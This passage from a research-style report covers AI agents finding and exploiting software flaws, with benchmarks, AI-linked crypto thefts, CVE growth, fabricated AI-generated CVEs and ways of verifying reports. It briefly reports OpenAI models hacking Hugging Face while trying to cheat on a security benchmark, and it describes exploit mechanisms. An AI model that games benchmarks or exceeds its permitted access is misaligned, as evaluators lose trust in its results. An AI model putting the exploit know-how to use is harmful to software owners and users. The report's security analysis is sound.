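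These scores are lower than the 56% from 2025 despite the newer models, but the tests differ. CyberChainBench allowed 30 minutes per case, while SCONE-bench took the best of eight one-hour attempts by several models. The detection score also depends on how agents label a flaw. When faulty arithmetic affected a price, agents often called the accounting error "price manipulation", which scored zero even if the agent had understood the problem.

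The models detected a smaller share of the flaws exploited in recent thefts. Opus 4.7 detected 36.3% of those in thefts before 2025 and 20.9% in later ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39.1% to 26.7%. Opus 4.7's success rate at writing exploits fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. This is probably because the models had read about the older thefts, which helps more with naming a flaw than with writing code to exploit it. The true gap may be wider, because some of the later thefts may also have been in the training data. The researchers treat everything from 2025 onwards as unseen by every model, but Xiao and colleagues put the training cutoff for Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.7, at June 2025.

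Results on new contracts are therefore likely to be closer to the lower figures, and even those come from contracts with a known flaw.

Unpublished source code makes the task harder still. A contract's bytecode, the compiled program on the blockchain, lacks the names and structure that make source code readable. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, started from SCONE-bench, by then 417 cases, and gave three models one 45-minute attempt at each case they could rebuild. A separate model compared each report with the known cause of the theft. These are the shares of 341 contracts for which each model identified the complete cause:

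| Model | Source code published | Bytecode only |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 32.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.2% | 9.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 14.4% | 7.3% |

Without source code, the models had between half and two thirds fewer successes, but an attacker who scans thousands of contracts needs only a few. These figures come from general-purpose models with standard tools, so a more specialised harness might do better. The same team found that splitting a contract's published and running code across several addresses hindered the agents even more than withholding the source.

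### Unknown flaws found since

Benchmarks of past thefts can't show whether agents find new flaws. EvoPoC, the system that Liang and colleagues built around their structured notes, reported 21 unknown flaws in real projects, and the developers acknowledged or patched 16. After the language model proposes an attack, one program checks that the contract's conditions allow it and another simulates whether it makes money. The system also reproduced 85 of 88 past attacks, but this is weaker evidence because the underlying model may have read about those attacks, even though the researchers kept them out of the notes.

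According to the researchers, these reports helped secure $70.6 million. The projects paid $2,900 in bounties, about $180 for each confirmed flaw. Bounties usually rise with severity, so either most of the flaws were minor or the projects underpaid. The $70.6 million is probably the total those projects held rather than the amount a thief could have taken.

Human researchers also work with agents, which makes it harder to say who found what. Gizmodo reported in December 2025 that a researcher at the security firm Spearbit had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help find a critical bug in the contracts of Aztec, a network built on Ethereum. zkSecurity, an auditing firm, describes two 2026 incidents involving zero-knowledge circuits, programs that let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. White-hat hackers used one flaw to rescue about $1.5 million, and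 a thief used the other to take 5 ether, Ethereum's currency. In both cases, the developers had not properly completed the setup procedure the proofs depend on. Audits usually don't cover that step, but zkSecurity says a very simple prompt detects the mistake immediately. The firm does not claim that AI found either flaw.

Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, reports that HackenProof, a bug-bounty platform for crypto projects, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. Immunefi, a competing platform, had 136% more submissions in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. Several platforms date the increase to February, when more capable models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came out. The counts include invalid and duplicate reports, so they reflect how much people are searching more closely than how many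 flaws they find.

### Thefts that people attribute to AI

If white hats can do this, thieves presumably can too, and security firms suspect they already have in several cases. The most discussed is the January 2026 theft from Truebit, a company that handles costly computations for other crypto projects. The attacker took 8,535 ether, about $26.4 million according to The Record.

Truebit's contract had been on Ethereum since 2021, and its source code was not public. For certain purchases, the formula that priced new tokens exceeded the largest number the contract could hold and wrapped around to a small one, so the attacker could create huge quantities of tokens for almost nothing and swap them for ether. MetaTrader's *Crypto Hackers Drain Over $36M From Protocols Using Unverified Contracts* notes that Truebit had used a compiler from before automatic protection against this mistake became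 standard. The team could have replaced the code, which is unusual for an old contract. Cantina, a security firm, counts each upgrade the team didn't make as a missed chance to catch the flaw.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, puts thefts from contracts without published source at more than $36 million, most of it from Truebit. Such contracts make good targets because bounty hunters don't read them and many bounty schemes exclude them. The effort of deciphering bytecode used to give them some protection, but Chainalysis argues that AI has reduced that effort and given attackers an advantage. According to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*, the company's main observation about Truebit is that the address that robbed it had drained a project called Sparkle of 5 ether twelve days earlier. Chainalysis infers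 that the thief was "methodically searching for vulnerabilities" and moving up from small targets to large ones.

That is decent evidence of a systematic search but weak evidence of AI. A patient person could have done the same with a decompiler, which turns bytecode back into readable code. Rekt's *Truebit* cites a firm that traced the attacker's funds back to November, which suggests weeks of preparation but fits either explanation. An expert quoted by DL News called Truebit a likely candidate for an AI-assisted theft, though the outlet noted that nobody had confirmed it.

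The broader evidence has the same weakness. DL News' *Crypto hack with AI stand to make millions of dollars* quotes Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken, who sees identical exploit attempts hitting many contracts at once and attackers probing thousands of contracts in minutes. He considers this consistent with "scripted or agent-driven" activity. But ordinary scripts have been able to send the same attack to many addresses for years. Only discovering a new flaw would need a language model, and the repeated attempts come after that step, so they don't show how the flaw was found.

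CertiK, another security firm, is more careful about attributing attacks to AI. It counted 344 incidents and more than $1.3 billion in losses across crypto projects in the first half of 2026. In an article carried by the crypto exchange LCX, its investigator Natalie Newson says it is difficult to prove whether an attacker used AI to find a flaw. A blockchain records every transaction in a theft but not how the thief prepared it. Newson instead looks for changes in attackers' behaviour, and has seen a large increase in attacks on older contracts and on contracts without published source code. Cheap AI analysis of neglected code would produce that pattern, and the bytecode results above show that such analysis is feasible. Better decompilers would also produce it, as would thieves copying one another after a success like Truebit.

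The evidence in other cases ranges from a specific claim to almost nothing. The most direct claim concerns the tools of a particular attacker, the thief who exploited a rounding flaw in Balancer. Huang, Ji and colleagues cite a report by the security firm Halborn that found indications of a language-model assistant in that theft. Those indications fall well short of proof, and even if the thief did use an assistant, it may only have helped write the exploit after a human had found the flaw.

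At the other end is the theft of $4.7 million from Secret Network's bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, states that the attackers used AI tools. But an AI system wrote that summary, and it based the claim on a news article's mention of how much better AI models have become at analysing old code, which is a general trend and not evidence about this theft.

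AI also gets mentioned after thefts that did not involve contract flaws. In October 2026 thieves broke into Binance, the largest crypto exchange, in an attack that affected about $6.3 billion in assets. The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reports no evidence that they used AI. The attack apparently began on an engineer's laptop, and the exchange's own systems then signed the withdrawals. CertiK's chief executive, Ronghui Gu, believes that AI helps attackers find flaws faster. But The Block's *'It's an unfair game'* (2026) also reports CertiK's view that attackers are turning from contract bugs to staff, suppliers and internal procedures. An agent cannot find weaknesses in those by reading a contract's code.

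## What have agents found in operating systems, libraries and apps?

Agents have found far more flaws in ordinary software than in smart contracts. According to Carlini and colleagues, by April 2026 Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Eighteen months earlier, it was still newsworthy for an agent to find a single flaw of this kind.

### From one flaw to thousands

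Big Sleep, an AI agent developed jointly by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, found a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software.

SQLite numbers a table's columns from zero and uses –1 to mean the row's built-in ID. One function didn't allow for –1 and used it to calculate a position in a short list, so it wrote to memory before the start of the list. The FFmpeg flaw came from a similar mistake, in which one piece of code treated a special value as an ordinary number.

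The team gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, recent changes to SQLite and asked it to look for related unfixed bugs, because similar bugs often remain after one is fixed. The flaw it found was only loosely related to the change it started from. The team then ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time and did not find the flaw, even though it had supplied the necessary keywords. It still thought a fuzzer built for SQLite would probably do at least as well as the agent, partly because the fuzzer it used works poorly on text formats like SQL.

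In July, Walker (2025) reported in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and might soon have used. Google's threat-intelligence staff had supplied clues that guided the agent's search.

A month later DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source projects in C and Java, in which the organisers had planted flaws. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model use. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%), up from 37% in the previous year's semifinal, and patched 43. DARPA originally gave the number of planted flaws as 70, which would make the share 77%. The systems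 also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and the average cost per task was about $152.

The 86% overstates what the language models contributed. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 flaws and found 34. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, partly because Java programs tend to require more structured inputs. The competitors found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, about a third of the total. That probably understates the advantage from AI, since the researchers pointed their fuzzer at the right entry points and ran it three times on each, for up to six hours per run.

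The ranking is an even weaker measure of skill at finding flaws. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori, which finished second and third, stopped working partway through, while Team Atlanta's kept running and scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

Later results have surpassed both projects. Big Sleep needed a recent code change as a starting point, while Mythos Preview needed only a one-paragraph prompt. The DARPA final turned up 18 real flaws in 54 million lines of code, and Anthropic alone has since reported more than 5,000. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the company fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Agents did not find all of these, since outside researchers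 also sent in more reports by March than in all of 2025. Google also still uses fuzzing, which it finds especially good at catching bugs caused by interactions between distant parts of the code.

### One test, two generations of model

These projects are hard to compare because each used different software, budgets and rules. Anthropic's crash tests avoid most of that problem by running different models once on each of the same 7,000 or so entry points. The entry points belong to roughly 1,000 repositories from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, so the easy crashes should mostly be gone already. Anthropic grades the results on five severity levels, from a basic crash to complete control of what the program does next.

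Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, compared with about 250–275 for Opus 4.6. It also produced a handful at levels 3 and 4, where Opus 4.6 had one, and ten at level 5, the top of the scale, where Opus 4.6 had none. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did about as well as Opus 4.6. The increase at level 5 matters most because those crashes are close to working exploits, while a level 1 crash may be only a nuisance.

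These numbers are not counts of separate flaws, because a repository has seven entry points on average and several may lead to the same mistake. The test gives each model the same number of runs, not the same budget, so part of the improvement may come from a newer model doing more work per run. Even Mythos Preview got no crash from more than 90% of the entry points, but with only one run each, that is weak evidence that those programs are sound.

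Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic didn't train the model specifically for this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, other companies' models should also gain it as they improve, and later reports fit that expectation. In late July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had together hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the models combined at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems.

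Mozilla, which had early access to Mythos Preview, also found 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. By May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*.

### Searching programs without the source code

Companies sell most commercial software as compiled machine code, without the source. An agent can still study the machine code with a decompiler, as it can with smart-contract bytecode.

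Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview write a plausible reconstruction of the missing source code. They then gave it the reconstruction and the original program, and asked it to look for flaws in the reconstruction and check them against the original. They report flaws that could crash servers remotely, flaws in smartphone firmware that gave full control of the phone, and ways for an ordinary user to take over a desktop computer. In April none of these had a public fix, so the researchers published only cryptographic fingerprints of two reports. Anyone can use these to check later that Anthropic hasn't changed the text, but they don't show that the reports are right.

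*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes SLYP, an agent used mainly on COM, a Windows mechanism that lets ordinary programs call functions in more privileged services. A memory error in one of those functions can let an ordinary user act with the service's privileges.

Many of these errors are race conditions, which depend on two operations happening at almost the same time. The researchers illustrate this with a 2024 flaw in a Windows printing service. Each call to one function releases an old block of memory, reserves a new one, records its address in a shared place and copies data into it. If two calls overlap, one can release the block that the other is about to write to. The function looks correct if you consider only one call at a time. To see the problem, an agent has to know that the service accepts several calls at once and notice that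 nothing stops them from overlapping.

The researchers tested SLYP and two general coding agents on 20 COM objects with 64 vulnerable functions:

| Tool | Vulnerable functions found, of 64 |
|---|---|
| SLYP | 64 |
| Codex | 61 |
| Claude Code | 49 |
| Best existing static analyser | at most 35, with many false alarms |

SLYP found every flaw on the list, but a list of known flaws may be incomplete. The general agents' result is more informative, because they found most of the flaws with their default tools. However, they couldn't prove them with those tools. SLYP produced a crash that a debugger confirmed in 67.5% of cases, while the general agents produced none until the researchers gave them SLYP's tools for exploring and debugging Windows programs, which made them competitive.

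Outside the benchmark, SLYP has found 39 zero-days, 31 in Windows services and 8 in drivers. Microsoft's security team received all of them, and 23 now have CVE numbers. The bounties total $203,000, or about $5,200 per flaw, compared with about $180 for each confirmed smart-contract flaw from EvoPoC. Bounty schemes differ, but payments of this size suggest that Microsoft took the flaws seriously.

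Keeping source code private therefore protects defenders less than it used to. Developers still have an advantage because their agents can read the original code with its names and comments, but an outsider's agent can now do a good part of the same work.

### The effect on public counts

Microsoft credits language models for the volume of security flaws it now fixes, as Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports. It releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, and in 2025 it fixed an average of about 100 flaws a month. Petri's *Microsoft’s March 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates Fix 8 Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) counted 84 fixes that month, and Petri counted 208 in June. Fadilpašić's *Microsoft just released its biggest Patch Tuesday ever* (2026) counted 622 in July. The number rose to nearly 1,000 in September. October's total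 was 1,413, compared with 1,273 for all of 2025, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026). Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 more in November. Outlets' counts differ slightly, but the trend is the same.

The CVE catalogue as a whole shows the same jump. These totals are sums of the monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*:

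| Year | CVEs published | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,647 | – |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 | +129% |

The catalogue was growing quickly before agents could do any of this. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* dates one acceleration to October 2022. Changes in reporting also affect the totals. In February 2024, the Linux project began giving CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes that it copied into older versions. But the earlier trend can't account for the growth in 2026. If the catalogue had grown by 40%, as it did in 2024, it would have reached about 67,000 entries by the end of the year, but it passed that number in September.

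About half of the entries published in 2026 are rated high or critical in severity, up from 41% in 2025. Epoch AI also tracks serious flaws published by 21 large organisations and projects, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Linux, to exclude noisy reports from less reputable sources. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, this group had never published more than about 490 in a month. The group published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The timing fits the spread of better models, though Epoch AI notes that growing interest in finding bugs may also explain part of the rise.

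A higher count doesn't mean that software has become worse, because most of these flaws were there already. The Next Web reports that companies found much of the record volume in their own products. Attackers have used very few of the flaws. In November Hackaday (2026) put the year's CVEs at about 95,000, of which only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. CyberScoop quotes Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, who by September had seen no matching spike in active exploits "yet". The government list covers only attacks that somebody has noticed, and a new flaw can take months to appear on it, so the 2026 figures won't be complete for some time.

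These counts also leave out most flaws that teams catch before release, because a CVE entry usually describes a flaw in software that people already use. The public record therefore mostly shows what agents find in released code.

### Old code and new code

The best-known flaws that agents have found are very old. They include the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD's file-sharing service, which copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space with room for 96. Chrome's agents found a flaw more than 13 years old. Carlini and colleagues suggest that people skip such code because they assume that "obviously someone would have checked that before".

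Discoveries like these are good evidence that agents can find flaws that reviewers and fuzzers miss. Nobody had reported the flaws, so the models can't have been repeating a report they had read. But the discoveries don't show how often agents would detect flaws in newly written code, which differs from old code in some ways that would raise the detection rate and others that would lower it.

Old, well-studied code has lost most of its easy flaws. Suppose a new program has 100 flaws, 50 easy and 50 hard, and that ordinary testing finds half of the remaining easy ones each year but only 5% of the hard ones. After ten years about 30 flaws are left, practically all of them hard. Now take an agent that finds 90% of easy flaws and 20% of hard ones:

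| | Flaws present | Agent finds | Detection rate | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New program | 100 | 55 | 55% | 45 |
| After ten years | 30 | 6 | 20% | 24 |

The numbers are invented, but whenever easy flaws disappear first, an agent should do better on new code and still leave more flaws behind there. The team about to release the new program would have more reason to worry, even though finding six flaws that had survived for ten years would make headlines.

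On the other hand, models have much more information about old code. Big Sleep's developers remarked that their agent seemed to know more about SQLite than they did, and it immediately used a suitable built-in feature when writing its tests. A model's training data probably includes the manuals, bug reports and discussions of a famous project, but it contains nothing about a company's new payment service. The team can supply some of this background. Google, for example, encourages Chrome's developers to write files that explain which parts of the code must not trust which others.

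There is less direct evidence about new code. The first SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found was in new code. An older copy of the same function didn't have the mistake, and the developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before any official release contained it. In the DARPA final, 30 of the 63 planted flaws were in recent changes to a project, the kind of code a team would check before merging it. Those changes were small, at most about 1,400 lines, and the organisers had written the flaws by hand. Some of the changes without a planted flaw ran to many thousands of lines, which makes them harder to search.

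The best evidence from everyday development comes from Google, whose agents scan changes to Chrome as developers submit them. In May 2026 the agents stopped more than 20 flaws, at least one of them critical, from reaching users. Google started doing this because periodic scans of the whole codebase couldn't keep up with the pace of changes.

A new change can also make old code unsafe. Google describes code that is safe until somebody makes a small, unrelated change elsewhere, as happened in NSS when the library gained a 23rd extension. Similarly, the choice of special value behind the FFmpeg flaw dates from 2003 but became dangerous only when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. An agent that had read only the 2010 changes might have missed the flaw, so a search before release has to cover the code around a change as well as the change itself.

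Google's figure of 20 flaws for May doesn't show how many others got through. Google's triage system records when each bug first entered the code, so if later searches turn up flaws that date from May 2026, they will show part of what the scans missed.

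## How is a reported flaw shown to be real?

A reported flaw is only a claim until somebody reproduces it, and the CVE catalogue does not require reproduction. In late July 2026 a GitHub account used a new repository to publish several dozen security advisories, many about SQLite, and CVE numbers followed. The US government's vulnerability database rated some of the reported flaws critical. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, at first gave one of them the maximum severity score of 10.

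In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, written for the security firm JFrog, Berger (2026) compared six of the entries with SQLite's source code. Two described functions that the affected version did not contain, and another cited line 3,555 of a file with 2,706 lines. Berger then ran each proof of concept under a sanitizer, and none caused a memory error. Three of the proofs were so malformed that SQLite rejected them before reaching the code in question. Of 55 advisories from the same account, 54 were fabricated and one contained a real bug.

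Berger thinks a language model wrote the fake reports. An AI-text detector supports this only weakly, but the reports also refer in detail to code that doesn't exist, which is a typical language-model mistake. Nobody caught them earlier because no step in the process requires a working proof of concept. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the catalogue, takes submissions through a public form without verifying who sends them. The government database used to analyse each entry by hand, but it largely stopped in February 2024 when the volume became too great. Hipp, who leads SQLite's development, complained in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE never contacted the project. Coopersmith reported in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026) that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis.

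### From crashes to opinions

A CVE number is therefore not proof. The table gives the usual forms of proof in rough order of strength, judged by how little each depends on somebody's opinion:

| Form of proof | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Crash under a sanitizer | The program misuses memory on this input | Whether an attacker can supply the input, and how much harm follows |
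| Theft on a forked chain | An attacker could have made money at that moment | Flaws that hurt others without paying the attacker |
| Executable probe | The exploit broke a rule that somebody wrote down | Rules that nobody wrote down |
| A second model's opinion | Another reading of the code supports the report | Whether both readings share a mistake |
| A human reviewer's judgement | A specialist believes the flaw is real | Whether the program's own maintainers agree |

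Human judgement comes last only because competent reviewers can disagree. Reviewers often reproduce the flaw themselves, and someone still has to decide whether a proven flaw matters.

Carlini and colleagues relied on AddressSanitizer, which puts forbidden zones around each block of memory and keeps freed blocks off limits for a while. It stops the program when a read or write lands somewhere forbidden. This works on any C program without information about the program's purpose, because no C program is supposed to write past the end of a block or use memory it has freed. Anthropic once sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them proved real.

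Flaws that are easier to prove are probably more likely to be made public. About two thirds of the 95 or so CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard are for reading or writing outside a block of memory or using memory already freed, and only five are for a bypassed login or a broken permission check. Part of the imbalance comes from the choice of projects, many of them written in C, but memory errors are also much easier to get through triage.

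Carlini and colleagues say that sanitizers perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinated ones. That is fair, but a real bug isn't always a security flaw. A proof of concept may call an internal function with values that no real program would pass to it. The sanitizer will still report the error, so someone has to work out whether an attacker could cause it.

Replaying a theft on a forked chain also requires little knowledge of the contract's purpose. SCONE-bench checks only that the agent gains at least 0.1 ETH or BNB. This check doesn't identify the mistake that allowed the theft, so a developer still has to read the exploit to fix the contract.

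### Why permission flaws are harder

Home Assistant is a system for controlling a home's lights, locks and other devices. Its phone app reports the phone's location, and the system can unlock the front door when the phone arrives home. Until 2026 the Android version accepted location updates from any other app on the phone, so a malicious app could falsely report that the owner had come home.

Nothing crashes when this happens. The app receives a location and passes it on as usual, so a sanitizer would report nothing. The behaviour is a flaw only because nobody except the Home Assistant app itself is allowed to report the phone's location, and a tool that hasn't been given this rule can't tell the attack from normal use.

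The same goes for business logic, the rules for what the software should do for its users, such as who may receive a refund and how often. Some flaws outside memory do break an obvious rule. A cryptography library must reject forged certificates, so accepting one is clearly a flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview built an exploit that forged certificates the wolfSSL library would accept. Most permission rules, though, are specific to one product, and developers often don't write them down.

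### MobileCybench

*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns security rules into programs called probes. After an exploit runs, each probe checks whether one rule still holds. The Home Assistant probe reads the phone's recorded location from the server and triggers if it differs from the value the researchers stored there beforehand. Because the probe doesn't depend on how an attack works, it can confirm a flaw that nobody knew about when the researchers wrote it. An agent found one such flaw, the location flaw, during the tests, and it is now CVE-2026-54318.

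The benchmark, published in September 2026, contains 13 open-source Android apps and 495 probes. Of these, 227 cover attacks by a malicious app on the victim's phone, and 187 cover attacks by someone elsewhere with an ordinary account on the app's server. The other 81 are checks that apply to any app, such as whether it crashed or leaked a planted secret.

To write a probe, the researchers decided what belonged to the victim and who was allowed to change it, then what trace a violation would leave, and finally how to read that trace from the phone or server. Probes ignore the attacking program's printed output, since an agent could fake a success message. No probe triggered in any app when the researchers ran an "attack" that did nothing.

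Five agents attacked the apps both as a malicious app and as a remote attacker, with and without the source code. They had two two-hour attempts at each task, and succeeded if either attempt triggered a probe. Without source code, the best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded as a malicious app against 7 of the 13 apps (53.8%). As a remote attacker it succeeded against 2 of 12 (16.7%), and the other four agents succeeded against the same two. Source code raised the overall success rate only from 28.8% to 32.8%, but with it the agents detected seven flaws that they never detected without it. The results probably understate what the two Claude models can do, because Opus 4.8 refused in 25% of its runs and Opus 5 in 42%.

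In 80 runs, a malicious app succeeded by breaking a rule specific to its target, without triggering the check for crashes or any other generic check. A harness that accepted only crashes as proof would have scored all 80 runs as failures.

A triggered probe identifies the broken rule but not the mistake in the code, and one mistake can break several rules. To count flaws, the researchers replayed each exploit on a copy of the app with one flaw repaired. If the effect disappeared, they attributed the exploit to that flaw. They traced the 124 successful runs to 19 distinct flaws, three of which accounted for 57 runs.

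Building the benchmark and running the agents uncovered 23 previously unreported flaws. Maintainers have so far validated 12 of them, patching 7 and acknowledging 5, and 6 have CVE numbers. This validation is the best evidence that the probes capture rules that matter in practice. The other 11 flaws are supported only by the researchers' judgement. The researchers worked out the rules partly from trial runs of agents, so the probes may be better at catching the kinds of flaw that agents already find.

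Writing the probes took about 30 hours per app, but a maintainer can reuse them. If a new report comes with an exploit, the maintainer can run it to see which rules it breaks, then group reports that break the same rule. If no probe triggers, the exploit broke none of the listed rules, but it could still do harm.

### Opinions from models and contractors

Most projects have no probes, so they depend on someone reading the report, and the cheapest reader is another model. Anthropic's harness uses a model to filter findings, but when Galea Curmi and Wilde tried this on another codebase, the models rejected about a tenth of the real flaws.

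A model can also approve a report that it should reject. In May, somebody with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl, a data transfer tool with more than 20 billion installations, on behalf of curl's developers. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, reports that the scan listed five "confirmed" security flaws, each of which the model had rechecked by reading the source code. Curl's security team examined the five for several hours and accepted only one as a security flaw, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

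Reading the code a third time would not have helped with those three, since the dispute was about what the curl project promises its users. Claude did better with the invented SQLite entries. Hipp says the Linux company SUSE gave it many of them, and it concluded that they were fabricated. That question is easier because it can be settled by checking whether a function exists in a given version.

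Human reviewers such as Anthropic's contractors reproduce the flaw themselves as well as reading the report. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. Their severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of them and was within one level in 98%.

A much larger sample followed in May. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings in open-source projects as high or critical, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of these:

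| Verdict on the 1,752 findings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

In the May sample, 90.6% of the findings rated high or critical were real, but more than a third of all those findings did not merit that rating. If the 89% agreement on severity from April had held, at least 89% would have kept their rating. The May figures are the better guide because the April sample was small and came from the project's first weeks.

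Some drop in the ratings was predictable even for a model that overrates findings as often as it underrates them. Reviewers who check only the findings rated high or critical will see the ones the model overrated but miss many of those it underrated, so the ratings they check will fall on average.

Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove to be of high or critical severity. Two assumptions behind this estimate turned out to matter: that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones, and that no two findings are the same flaw.

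### What maintainers found

By October, human checking had become the bottleneck, and Anthropic started OSS Scanner, a free service that sends projects findings that no human has checked. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, examined 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical, in 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

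Curl signed up, and on 5 November its maintainers received 45 reports at once. Four days later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 34 that were public. Curl had decided that 19 were not security flaws and accepted six as low-severity flaws, and nine were awaiting a decision. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives a later tally for all 45, in which five were low-severity security flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

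Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the batch, compared with about 43% of the security reports curl had received earlier in the year. AI models find many bugs that no user has ever run into, because the models combine options and sequences of calls that real applications would never use. Stenberg also finds the reports far too long, but made-up ones have been "practically gone" since spring, and the reports now usually include a program that triggers the problem.

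The same scanner had already found a much worse flaw in curl, which Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, reported on 15 September. Curl could go on using the record of an upload after freeing the memory that held it, and in rare conditions a malicious server might have run its own code on the user's machine. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated its severity high, a rating it had given only two other flaws since 2021. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and Stenberg recommends reading it.

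The OpenSSL project, which maintains the encryption library behind much of the internet, described a similar workload in Infosecurity Magazine. It received a little over 400 vulnerability reports in 12 months, and about one in ten (43) led to a published CVE. It now receives up to 70 reports a month, compared with about nine a month in 2025. Each needs an experienced engineer, and incorrect reports can take longer than real ones because ruling out an exploit is often harder than confirming one. The one-in-ten rate doesn't measure any AI model's accuracy, because the reports came from all kinds of people and tools, and several could describe the same flaw, which would get only one CVE.

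Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, quoted by Help Net Security, says an engineer can verify one of Anthropic's AI reports right away when it includes a working exploit. He found the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but considers Anthropic's as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

### Why the rates disagree

Here are the main results side by side. The last column gives the stricter test that each group of reviewers applied:

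| Findings | Judged by | Real mistake in the code | Passed a stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,752 rated high or critical, May | Mostly Anthropic's contractors | 90.6% | 62.4% were high or critical |
| 97 in the OSS Scanner test | Penetration testers | 99% | 88% met the disclosure criteria |
| 5 from the Mythos scan of curl | Curl's security team | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 was a security flaw |
| 45 from OSS Scanner on curl | Curl's maintainers | 91% | 11% were security flaws |

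The last row explains much of the dispute. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a genuine mistake that curl's maintainers wanted to fix, close to the 90.6% in Anthropic's own sample. Only five (11%) met curl's definition of a security flaw. People can therefore cite the same reports to argue that the scanner is excellent or that it wastes maintainers' time.

The true-positive rate on Anthropic's dashboard includes real flaws that the maintainers won't fix, for instance because the affected code is rarely reachable. Anthropic counts these because its contractors give their verdict before the maintainers have seen the report. It acknowledges that the contractors are sometimes wrong. Curl's maintainers have tightened their definition of a security flaw and now exclude problems that seem too unlikely, partly because every official flaw makes work for everyone who uses curl. So some of the 36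 "ordinary bugs" might have counted as low-severity flaws a year earlier.

Anthropic pays the contractors and gains from a high rate, while an overloaded maintainer saves work by rejecting a report, so both have reasons to be biased. Both counts may be right, but curl's matters more in practice because the project decides which of its flaws get a CVE number.

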